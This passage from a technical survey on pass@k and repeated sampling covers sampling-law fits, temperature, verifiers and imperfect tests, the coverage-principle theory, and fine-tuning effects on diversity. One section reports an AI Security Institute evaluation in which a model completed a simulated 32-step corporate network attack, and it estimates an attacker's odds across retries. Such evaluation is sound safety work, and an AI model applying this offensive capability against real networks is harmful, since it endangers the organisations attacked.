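|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.6% | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | 6.591 | 0.280 | 3.1% | 61% |
| Pythia 1B | 5.452 | 0.315 | 7.1% | 74% |
| Pythia 12B | 4.113 | 0.370 | 17% | 87% |

Larger Pythia models succeed more often on the first attempt and also gain faster from extra attempts. Based on the fitted constants, raising the success rate on MATH from 10% to 25% takes about 14 times as many attempts for the smallest model but only about 4 times as many for the largest. Brown and colleagues also found that the curves of models from the same family look alike on a logarithmic axis, apart from a shift to the left or right. For Pythia this is only approximate, because an exact shift would leave b unchanged.

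### Where the law breaks down

The formula can't be exact at small k. A second attempt can at most double the chance of success, but the constants for Pythia 70M give a pass@2 that is 2.7 times pass@1. The fits are therefore too low at the start of the curve. For Pythia 160M, the formula gives a pass@1 of 0.14%, about half the 0.27% that Brown and colleagues measured.

The theorem also applies only when k is large enough for pass@k to be close to 1. Pythia 70M is still at about 26% after 10,000 attempts, so the theorem alone does not explain why the formula fits that model's curve. Schaeffer and colleagues have more direct evidence for their explanation. They fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates, calculated the exponent from it, and got values close to those from fitting the pass@k curve itself. The fitted distribution also gives better forecasts for large k than extending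 the curve does, which is consistent with later work by Kazdan and colleagues.

Even from 10,000 attempts, we can learn little about problems that a model solves far less than once in 10,000 attempts on average. Some could be impossible for the model, in which case pass@k would level off below 1. One GSM8K problem in the sample has a wrong answer key, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so its pass@k stopped at 127 out of 128. The weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes gave the wrong answer and was marked correct.

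Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why difficulty distributions have the required shape. Benchmark designers may choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to write about clean power laws than irregular curves. Either way, the exponent depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. Replacing the hardest tenth of the problems could change the exponent even if the model stayed the same.

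### Temperature and other sampling settings

The difficulty distribution also changes with the sampling settings, so each pass@k curve describes a model at one temperature. A small example shows why the best temperature rises with k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the model always chooses between two candidate tokens. The first problem requires 20 routine choices, and at a temperature of 1 the model makes each one correctly with probability 0.98. The second depends on one unusual idea, to which the model gives a probability of 0.1.

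| Temperature | p on routine problem | p on unusual problem | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

A lower temperature prevents careless errors on routine problems but makes the model less likely to try an unusual idea. It works better when the model gets only one attempt. With a hundred attempts, a higher temperature works better, because the model can make many careless errors and still solve the routine problems, and it has to find the unusual idea only once.

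Chen and colleagues found that Codex's best temperature was higher for pass@100 than for pass@1, which fits this pattern. They saw something similar in a commercial code-completion model from Tabnine, reporting its pass@1 at a temperature of 0.4 and its pass@100 at 0.8. These are small models from 2021 writing short functions, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to current reasoning models than the exact temperatures. A reasoning model may sample thousands of tokens before it answers, so at a high temperature an attempt has many more chances to go wrong.

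Brown and colleagues used one temperature per benchmark for all values of k: 0.5 for Lean proofs, 0.6 for GSM8K, MATH and CodeContests, and 1.6 for SWE-bench Lite. They chose 1.6 after trying four temperatures between 1.0 and 1.8 on 50 of the test problems. Such a high temperature may lower the single-attempt score, which would account for part of the rise from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. A fairer measure of the gain from repeated sampling would compare the best pass@1 with the best pass@250, each at its own temperature.

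### Finding the correct attempt

GSM8K and MATH have no tests or proof checker that a user could run on a new problem. Brown and colleagues therefore compared pass@k with three ways of choosing a final answer: taking a majority vote, picking the answer that a reward model scores highest, and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

None of the three selection methods improved much after about 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the largest gain from any method was from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, the model had produced a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but that method had selected a correct answer for only 53.

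Unlike voting, a reward model could in principle identify a rare correct answer, but it has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a reward model gives its top score to every correct attempt and also to 1% of the wrong ones. Among 10,000 attempts, about 10 correct answers and 100 wrong ones share the top score, so picking one of them at random gives a correct answer about 9% of the time. Further attempts leave this rate about the same, because they add correct and wrong top-scoring answers in the same proportion.

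The plateau was observed with these particular methods and may not apply to others. The reward model was a general-purpose one with 8 billion parameters, and a scorer trained specifically in mathematics might do much better. Brown and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from the smaller Llama model and judged more than 90% of it valid, which suggests that a better scorer would usually have sound reasoning to detect.

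The choice of score also mattered in earlier experiments with Codex. Chen and colleagues found that picking the program with the highest average log probability per token did better than picking at random, but picking by total log probability could do slightly worse. The total falls with every extra token, so it favours short programs whether or not they are correct.

### Imperfect tests

Unit tests used to select among samples can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with such solutions in Python, at least one of these solutions failed the tests. Some problems allow several valid outputs while the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's rules. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 problems had tests that could give different results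 for the same patch on different runs.

Rejecting correct programs wastes attempts, though a later correct attempt may still pass. Accepting wrong programs does more damage, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct and f the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. If a system keeps sampling until a program passes, and the tests accept every correct program, the result is correct with probability

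p/(p + f).

More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. For a proof checker that never accepts a false proof, f is zero and the limit doesn't apply.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used existing extended versions of both benchmarks, with many more tests, to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

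Weaker models produced such false positives more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt from GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling. The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Experiments that select and score solutions with the same tests, as Brown and colleagues' did, cannot detect this problem.

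False positives also become more common as the limit on attempts rises, even though every attempt has the same p and f, because the mix of problems changes. Easy problems get a passing program within a few attempts, so the later passes come from hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a benchmark has one easy problem, with p = 0.8 and f = 0.01, and one hard problem, with p = 0.01 and f = 0.02. The system returns the first program that passes, or nothing if none does. A correct program earns one point. The last two columns give the average score per problem when a wrong program loses one point and when it loses four.

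| Maximum attempts | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.015 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.026 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.035 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.538 | 0.094 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| No limit | 0.660 | 0.340 | 0.32 | −0.70 |

With the original tests, pass@k on this benchmark would approach 100%, but a third of the returned programs would be wrong. The best limit is three attempts if the penalty for a wrong program is one point, and two if it is four points, even though there is no penalty for making more attempts.

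Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real samples, with 200 attempts per HumanEval problem and penalties for a false positive ranging from zero to eight times the benefit of a correct program. When the penalty was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempt. Results varied more at lower penalties. False positives rose quickly with k for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, for which many more attempts were worthwhile. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this difference.

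These low limits apply to short functions with tests that check little, and better tests would raise them. In practice, the tests could just as well be worse. Human programmers wrote HumanEval's tests, but a developer who uses repeated sampling on new code may have to rely on tests that a model wrote. Stroebl and colleagues did not study model-written tests.

### When one success is enough

Recent evaluations of frontier systems often involve few attempts because each attempt is long and expensive. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was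 the first to finish the whole attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

With 3 correct answers in 10 samples, the estimate of pass@1 is 0.3. The standard estimator gives a pass@3 of 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71, and a pass@5 of about 0.92. On a single task like this one, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of independent attempts. The decline is slower in a benchmark average, because tasks vary in difficulty.

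With only ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the single-attempt success rate is wide, running from about 0.07 to 0.65. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, raising the pass@3 estimate to 0.97. On its own, the change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally capable models could easily differ that much in ten attempts. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

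These rates also depend on how long each attempt may run. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects a larger budget to improve the results further. A total budget of 300 million tokens allows three attempts or one attempt three times as long, and pass@3 at the original limit doesn't show which is better. Failed attempts also differ in how far they got, which pass@k doesn't measure. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

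Pass@3 is the relevant number for an attacker who can start again after each failure and needs to get in only once. The simulated network fits that assumption unusually well because it had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. On a defended network, a failed attempt could end the campaign. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of locking the attacker out, three attempts succeed 44% of the time, compared with 66% when failures have no consequences. Even unlimited attempts would succeed only 46% of the time.

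One success is also enough for a mathematician who wants a proof and has a proof checker, because failed attempts don't make a correct proof less valuable. But it isn't enough for a company that needs an agent to complete a task every time. At a success rate of 0.3, the chance that three runs all succeed is less than 3%.

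## Theory: why lower loss need not mean higher pass@k

Very small examples show that a slight change in cross-entropy loss per token can change pass@k a lot, and that two models with equal loss can have quite different pass@k scores.

### Length

Suppose a problem has only one correct solution, which is 200 tokens long. The model's chance of writing it is the product of 200 token probabilities, so an average loss of L nats per token gives a success probability of e^(−200L). A loss of 0.05 gives e^(−10), or about 0.00005. A loss of 0.02 gives e^(−4), or about 0.018. Reducing the loss from 0.05 to 0.02 therefore raises pass@100 from about 0.005 to 0.84. For an even chance of success, the model needs about 15,000 attempts at the higher loss and 38 at the lower.

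The probability of sampling the solution depends on its total loss, summed over all its tokens. If the solution were 2,000 tokens long, the same two losses per token would give probabilities of e^(−100) and e^(−40), and no realistic number of attempts would find it.

Most real problems have many correct solutions, and the success probability is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the 200-token solution has ten places where either of two wordings would do, which makes 1,024 correct solutions. One model always writes the reference wording, and another chooses at random in each place. Both solve the problem every time, so both have a pass@k of 1. But the loss on the reference solution is zero for the first model and 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, for the second. That is a difference of 0.035 nats per token, slightly more than the difference that raised pass@100 from 0.005 to 0.84.

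The comparison reverses if the evaluation text uses all 1,024 wordings equally often. The first model gives 1,023 of them a probability of zero, so its average loss is infinite, even though it still solves the problem every time.

### Averaging over problems

Suppose a benchmark has two problems with one correct response each. Model A gives both correct responses a log probability of −4. Model B gives them log probabilities of −1 and −7. Both models have an average loss of 4 nats per response.

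| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.018 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.184 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

B is ten times as likely as A to succeed on a single attempt, but A overtakes it at about 40 attempts. Small changes to B can make the model with the lower loss score worse. If B's second log probability were −6.8, B would have a lower loss than A but also a lower pass@1,000 (0.84, compared with 1.00 for A). If it were −7.2, B would have a higher loss than A but ten times its pass@1. Loss therefore doesn't determine a model's pass@k or which of two models scores higher.

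Average loss and pass@k can disagree at large k because pass@k has a threshold. A response with probability 1/k turns up at least once in k attempts about 63% of the time. With ten times that probability it almost always turns up, and with a tenth of it, only about 10% of the time. When each problem has one correct response, pass@k is therefore roughly the share of problems on which the total loss is below log k. For k = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9 nats. A's loss is well below it on both problems, while B's loss on its harder problem is just above it. B's advantage on its easier problem counts fully in the average loss but adds almost nothing to pass@1,000, because pass@k at large k depends on the harder problems.

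### The coverage profile

Fan Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, build a theory around this kind of threshold. Let D(y | x) be the probability that the data distribution gives to response y after prompt x, and M(y | x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[ D(y | x) / M(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random prompt and y a random response from the data distribution. It is the share of such responses to which the model gives at least N times less probability than the data distribution does. Despite the name, a lower value is better. It also differs from what Brown and colleagues call coverage, which is pass@k itself.

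Using a ratio solves part of the problem of multiple solutions. If the data distribution spreads its probability evenly over a billion good solutions, a model that gives each one a probability of one in a billion matches that distribution exactly, even though its loss on any single solution is about 21 nats.

Sequence-level KL divergence is the average of the log of the same ratio, log(D/M), over responses from the data distribution. The coverage profile is the share of those responses for which log(D/M) is at least log N, so it measures the upper tail of the distribution whose mean is the KL divergence. The cross-entropy of whole responses equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model.

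Fan Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile controls best-of-N sampling with a perfect judge, which is the same as pass@k. The guarantee compares the model with any reference distribution over responses, such as one that always produces correct solutions. If Cov_N relative to that reference is at most one half, and the model makes k ≥ 2N log(1/ε) attempts, its success rate falls short of the reference's by at most Cov_N + ε. For example, if Cov_100 is 0.05 relative to an always-correct reference and ε is 0.01, then 922 attempts are enough for a pass@k of at least 0.94.

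They also prove a result in the other direction. For any k, there is a definition of a correct response under which the model's success rate over k attempts is lower than the reference's single-attempt rate by at least half of Cov_2k. The proof counts a response as correct only if the model gives it at least 2k times less probability than the reference does. One attempt by the model then succeeds at most 1/(2k) as often as one by the reference, so k attempts succeed at most half as often.

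A good coverage profile guarantees a high pass@k, but a poor one doesn't imply a low pass@k on any particular benchmark, because the second result uses a definition of correctness that depends on which responses the model misses. For example, the model that always writes the same one of 1,024 wordings misses the other 1,023, so its coverage profile is 0.999 for every N, but its pass@1 is 1.

The training data must also contain correct solutions. Suppose solutions drawn from the data distribution are correct 10% of the time for a given problem. If the model's coverage profile relative to the data is ε at N/10, its coverage profile relative to correct solutions can be as high as 10ε at N.

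### What KL divergence can guarantee

A small enough KL divergence does guarantee good coverage. Let r be the ratio D/M. The KL divergence equals the average of r log r − r + 1 over the model's own responses. This function is never negative, and when r ≥ N it is at least r × (log N − 1 + 1/N). The average of r over the model's responses, counting only those with r ≥ N, is exactly Cov_N. Therefore KL ≥ Cov_N × (log N − 1 + 1/N), and dropping the small 1/N term gives

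Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

KL divergence can be too large on long responses for the bound to be useful. A gap of 0.025 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 2,000 tokens. With N = 1,000, log(N/e) is about 5.9, so the bound on Cov_N is about 8.5, which adds no information because Cov_N is a probability and can't exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a coverage profile of at most 0.1, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.6 nats for the whole response.

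Two models with the same KL divergence of 50 nats can have very different values of Cov_1,000. A model that gives every response in the data e^50 times too little probability has a Cov_1,000 of 1. Another might match the data almost exactly on 99% of responses and give the rest e^5,000 times too little probability, which makes its Cov_1,000 0.01.

Fan Chen and colleagues combine this bound with the best-of-N guarantee and show that guaranteeing a success rate within ε of the target would take about exp(KL/ε) attempts. For a KL divergence of 50 nats and ε = 0.1, that is about e^500 attempts. They also prove that no much tighter bound holds for every pair of distributions, and that even a one-parameter language model can have a KL divergence of at least H/(4n) after training on n responses of length H. Any useful guarantee for long responses therefore can't rely on KL divergence.

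### Why coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy

The simplest example is a model whose entire response is a single 0 or 1. Suppose the data distribution produces a 1 with probability 0.001, and the model learns this probability by counting 1s in its training data. With 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a 1. In that case, the model gives 1 a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model misses only a response with probability 0.001, so its coverage profile is 0.001 for every N of 2 or more.

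With 10,000 examples, about ten 1s are likely to appear, and the model's estimate of the probability of a 1 is at least half the true value about 97% of the time. When it is, the model gives both responses at least half their true probability, so the coverage profile is zero for any N above 2. The rarer response is either so rare that missing it hardly matters or common enough for the model to have learned it.

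The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* extends this to a general class of models. It concerns the model in the class with the highest likelihood on n training examples, and it assumes that the class contains the true data distribution. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) × min over ε of [log C(ε)/n + ε] + [log C(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and c is another constant. The covering number C(α) measures how rich the model class is. It is the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class is within α of a representative in log probability, for every prompt and response.

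The first term requires a fine description of the class, with a small ε, but shrinks as N grows. The second term covers responses too rare to learn, like the 1s in the example. It doesn't have the factor 1/log N, but it needs only a coarse description of the class, because a difference of much less than log N can't turn a covered response into an uncovered one. Coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy in the sense that neither term depends directly on response length, whereas the comparable bound on KL divergence has an extra factor that can grow in proportion to length. For a linear model with few parameters, the coverage bound grows only with the logarithm of length.

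The proof relies on the logarithmic penalty for giving a training response too little probability. If a model gives a response at least N times less probability than the true distribution does, its log-likelihood on that response is lower by at least log N nats. If this happens for a share s of the n training responses, the total penalty is at least s × n × log N. The model can gain some likelihood elsewhere by fitting chance features of the data, but by at most G. If the penalty exceeds the gain, the model has lower likelihood than the true distribution and training would not select it, so the selected model must have s ≤ G/(n log N). A response that is short by 5,000 nats raises the KL divergence far more than one short by 10, but both count equally as uncovered in this argument.

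A larger N helps only modestly, since going from N = 100 to N = 10,000 halves the factor 1/log N. The theorem also describes the exact best fit to the data, while developers train models by small steps of gradient descent. Fan Chen and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent with one pass over the data can bring back a dependence on response length, even in linear models. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient removes this dependence. They speculate that Adam, a widely used training algorithm that also rescales its steps, may have a similar advantage.

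### The graph-reasoning experiments

To test the theory, Fan Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph in the first experiment has a start, a target and eight layers of four nodes between them. In six of the layers, only one node leads onward. In each of the other two, two nodes lead onward, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, so there are four complete paths. A rule determines which one the training data follow.

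In 90% of the fine-tuning graphs, the correct path takes the node whose parity matches the layer's number, and in the other 10% it takes the opposite node. Which rule applies depends on a calculation over half of the graph's nodes, which is too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. The model has already seen both rules equally often in pretraining, along with a third kind of graph with a randomly chosen path.

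The KL divergence kept falling throughout the 50,000 steps of fine-tuning. The coverage profile improved at first but worsened in the second half, as the model fitted the common rule better and the rare one worse. Across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the two measures predicted pass@k about equally well when k was small, but the coverage profile predicted it better when k was large.

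A simplified calculation shows how lower loss can come with lower pass@k here. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, and follows the common rule with probability q and the rare rule otherwise.

| q | Average loss per path | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.957 |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, the true frequency of the common rule, but a model that splits its attempts evenly between the rules has a higher pass@8. The difference almost disappears by 100 attempts. It would persist over more attempts if training pushed q well above 0.9.

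The second experiment varied the length of the path, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, there was a choice at half of the layers, and the correct path followed a rule that the model could not learn from the available data. In the last 1%, the path in the data was drawn at random from 16 valid paths. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

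The difference comes from the graphs with the hard rule. A model that guesses evenly at every choice has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the correct path with 8 layers, and a 1 in 4,096 chance with 24. Its shortfall in log probability therefore triples, from 2.8 to 8.3 nats. But at N = 10, for instance, these graphs are uncovered at both lengths and contribute the same 5% to the coverage profile.

Both experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but the researchers designed the graph mixtures to produce these effects. The experiments therefore do not show how often pretraining on ordinary text would produce them.

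### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers commonly save many checkpoints and continue with the one that has the lowest loss on held-out text. In the first graph experiment, this rule would select a checkpoint saved after the coverage profile had started to worsen. Fan Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. It compares each checkpoint with every other one and computes the share of held-out responses to which the other assigns at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score.

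Suppose a late checkpoint gives 90% of the held-out responses twice the probability that an early checkpoint does, but gives the other 10% a hundredth of the probability. Its average loss is lower by about 0.16 nats per response. With N = 50, the early checkpoint still wins the tournament, because the late one falls too far behind on 10% of the responses and the early one never does.

In the graph experiment, the tournament selected checkpoints with better pass@k than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. It takes little computation because it needs only the probabilities that each checkpoint gives to existing responses. Its theoretical guarantee allows some loss of quality, because it compares the winner at a larger N with the best candidate at a smaller N. The method also can't detect a weakness that all the checkpoints share, because none of them would give the neglected responses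 more probability.

### Limits of the theory

Without realisability, the assumption that the model class contains the true data distribution, maximum likelihood can select a model with worse coverage. Suppose the class has only two models. The first gives the right responses 10% too little probability on 99% of prompts and matches the data on the rest. The second matches the data on the 99% but gives the right responses a thousand times too little probability on the other 1%. Their KL divergences are about 0.10 and 0.07 nats, so with enough data maximum likelihood selects the second model, although its Cov_1,000 is 0.01 and the first model's is zero. Under realisability, the class would also contain a model that matched the data everywhere, and maximum likelihood would select it. Fan Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this failure, but they also find that the absence of the true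 distribution does less harm in some classes with a convex structure.

Researchers also can't measure the coverage profile of an ordinary language model, because nobody knows the probability that the data distribution gives to a whole response. They can't measure KL divergence for the same reason, but they can measure cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on it. Distillation is an exception, because the model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

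For reasoning problems, the coverage profile can be too strict, because it counts a missing line of reasoning against the model even when the model reaches the same answer another way. Fan Chen and colleagues describe an answer-level version that adds up the probabilities of all lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer. This version matches pass@k on final answers more closely, but their theorem concerns whole responses.

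*The Coverage Principle* proves its guarantees for best-of-N sampling, which always draws from the same model. In reinforcement learning, the attempts come from a model that keeps changing, so good coverage at the start may not last (*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, 2026). Some evidence from real language models suggests that initial coverage matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that had almost no chance of producing a target behaviour before training failed to learn it from a sparse reward, given only when the model produced the behaviour. This supports the link between the starting probability and later training, but it doesn't test whether lower pretraining loss improves coverage.

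### Overconfidence from fine-tuning

Another group, Feng Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), provides direct evidence in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* that more cross-entropy training can lower pass@k. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give the final answer directly, with no reasoning, and tested it on 500 others. One epoch is one pass over the training problems.

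| Epochs | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Every extra epoch raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaved similarly, with pass@4k falling from 84.2% to 65.9% over the four epochs.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the smaller model's pass@4k fell even further, from 80.5% to 35.8%. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time. The high score after one epoch probably reflects varied guesses more than mathematical ability, and the later decline shows that the guesses became less varied.

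Feng Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. The model's probability for its greedy answer rose during training, but only a small share of its most confident answers were correct. A model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer tends to repeat it, so further attempts add little.

They also examined which training problems cause the damage. Early in the first epoch, further training on problems at any difficulty level improved a smooth measure of pass@256 on the test set. Near the end of the epoch, training on the second-easiest level no longer helped, and training on the easiest level made the measure worse.

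Suppose a model has two candidate answers to each problem, and the first is correct 60% of the time and the second 40%. With one attempt, the model does best by always giving the first answer. With two attempts, it does best by giving the first answer with probability 60% on each attempt, and with ten attempts, 51%. Feng Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best probability to give the most likely answer, for any number of candidates, and both bounds fall as the number of attempts grows.

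The same example shows why it matters whether the loss comes from training problems or new ones.

| Probability of first answer | Loss on new problems | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The overconfident model has a better pass@1 but a much worse pass@10, and a higher loss on new problems. Training for several epochs can still produce such a model, because it can memorise the training answers and lower its training loss by becoming more certain. The GSM8K run by Cobbe and colleagues followed the same pattern. The Llama results therefore show that minimising loss on a small, repeated training set can lower pass@k. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, where most of the text is new to the model.

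### A loss that targets pass@k

Feng Chen and colleagues propose training directly for success within N attempts. Their loss, called direct coverage optimisation (DCO), is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Its gradient equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N − 1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 1, F is always 1 and the method is ordinary cross-entropy training. With N = 256, F is about 0.88 when p = 0.001, 0.21 when p = 0.01, and almost zero when p = 0.05. Training therefore stops raising the probability of an answer once the model is likely to find it within 256 attempts, and focuses on harder problems.

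In the direct-answer experiments, models trained with DCO were less confident and had higher pass@k at large k. The best value of N for training was close to the number of attempts allowed in the test, and models trained for many attempts did poorly when allowed only a few.

The effect was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. With ordinary training on worked solutions, pass@64 on MATH rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and was 60.9% after five, a decline small enough to be noise. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so training can raise the probability of one solution's wording without raising the probability of one answer by as much. An approximate form of DCO reached 64.3% after five epochs, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for ordinary training. The approximation also takes a lot of compute, because the model must generate many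 attempts at each problem during training to estimate p.

The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs in Lean and gave it about 4,000 attempts per theorem. Limiting the model's confidence at each proof step raised the success rate on a set of 2,000 theorems from 55.6% to at most 56.5%, a gain too small to be sure of. Combining five models with different confidence limits reached 62.2%, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts. Some of that gain could come simply from combining five separately trained models. Too much exploration also makes long proofs harder to find. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 4 options at each of four steps, it finds a particular proof about once in 256 attempts, but with 32 options it does so only about once in a million.

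### Later evidence on fine-tuning

Several later studies also find that fine-tuning can narrow a model's range of responses. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that standard cross-entropy fine-tuning consistently reduces diversity. *PriFT* (2026) compares ways of weighting tokens when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. DFT, an established method, does well at small k but levels off sooner than the others. PriFT, which uses the pretrained model to set the weights, performs well from 1 to 64 attempts. Similarly, reinforcement-trained models can outperform their base models at small k but fall behind them at large k.

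*TailSFT* (2026) gives a test for when narrowing is likely to do harm. Among problems the base model can already solve, it compares the pass@k lost through standard fine-tuning with the pass@k gained. When more is lost than gained, its alternative to standard fine-tuning preserves or improves pass@k by training less on responses whose probability has already risen. DCO uses a similar principle.

Making a model less certain does not by itself raise pass@k. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a training term that rewarded uncertainty across all tokens made the model less certain but did not improve pass@32. Extra randomness helps only where there are several reasonable ways to continue. Elsewhere it mostly adds errors, as a high sampling temperature does.

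In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues give the clearest counterexample to the idea that repeating training data harms pass@k. They fine-tuned base models on long worked solutions, varying how often each solution was repeated while keeping the number of training updates at 51,200. The table gives results for Olmo3-7B, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column is pass@16 for AIME and pass@4 for GPQA.

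| Epochs | Different solutions | Accuracy per attempt | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 63.8% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% |

Repetition raised both scores until the model had memorised the training solutions, even though the loss on held-out solutions kept rising. A developer who chooses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would expect pass@k to fall as that loss rises. Two Qwen models also improved at first, but their pass@k declined after 16 epochs. The smaller model's pass@k fell from 50.7% at 16 epochs to 37.6% at 128.

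Much of the early gain may come from learning to finish responses within the 30,000-token limit, since a response that never reaches an answer can't be correct. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses after one epoch and about 89% after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues found no definite explanation for the rest of the benefit. They made at most 16 attempts per problem, so their results don't show whether repeating training data lowers pass@k at the hundreds or thousands of attempts where Feng Chen and colleagues saw the largest declines.

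## Pretraining sweeps: forecasting pass@k from compute and likelihood

The fine-tuning experiments don't show what happens to pass@k in pretraining, where lower loss comes from larger models and more text. Researchers study this with pretraining sweeps, in which they train or reuse a series of models of increasing size, measure how often each one solves a set of problems, and fit a formula to the results. If the formula also predicts the pass rate of a larger model that wasn't used in the fit, developers could use it to forecast reasoning performance before paying for the full training run.

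### The GPT-4 forecast

An early forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and registered the predictions before training finished. The formula was a power law,

−mean(log p) = a·C^(−b),

where p is the single-attempt success probability on a problem, C is the training compute, and the mean runs over problems. The constants a and b come from the smaller models.

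If a small model never solves one of the problems, its estimated p is zero and the mean becomes infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once given a large sample budget. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult they were for smaller models. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

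This was an impressive result over a thousandfold gap in compute, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute. It also gives little evidence about pass@k at large k, which depends mostly on the hardest problems.

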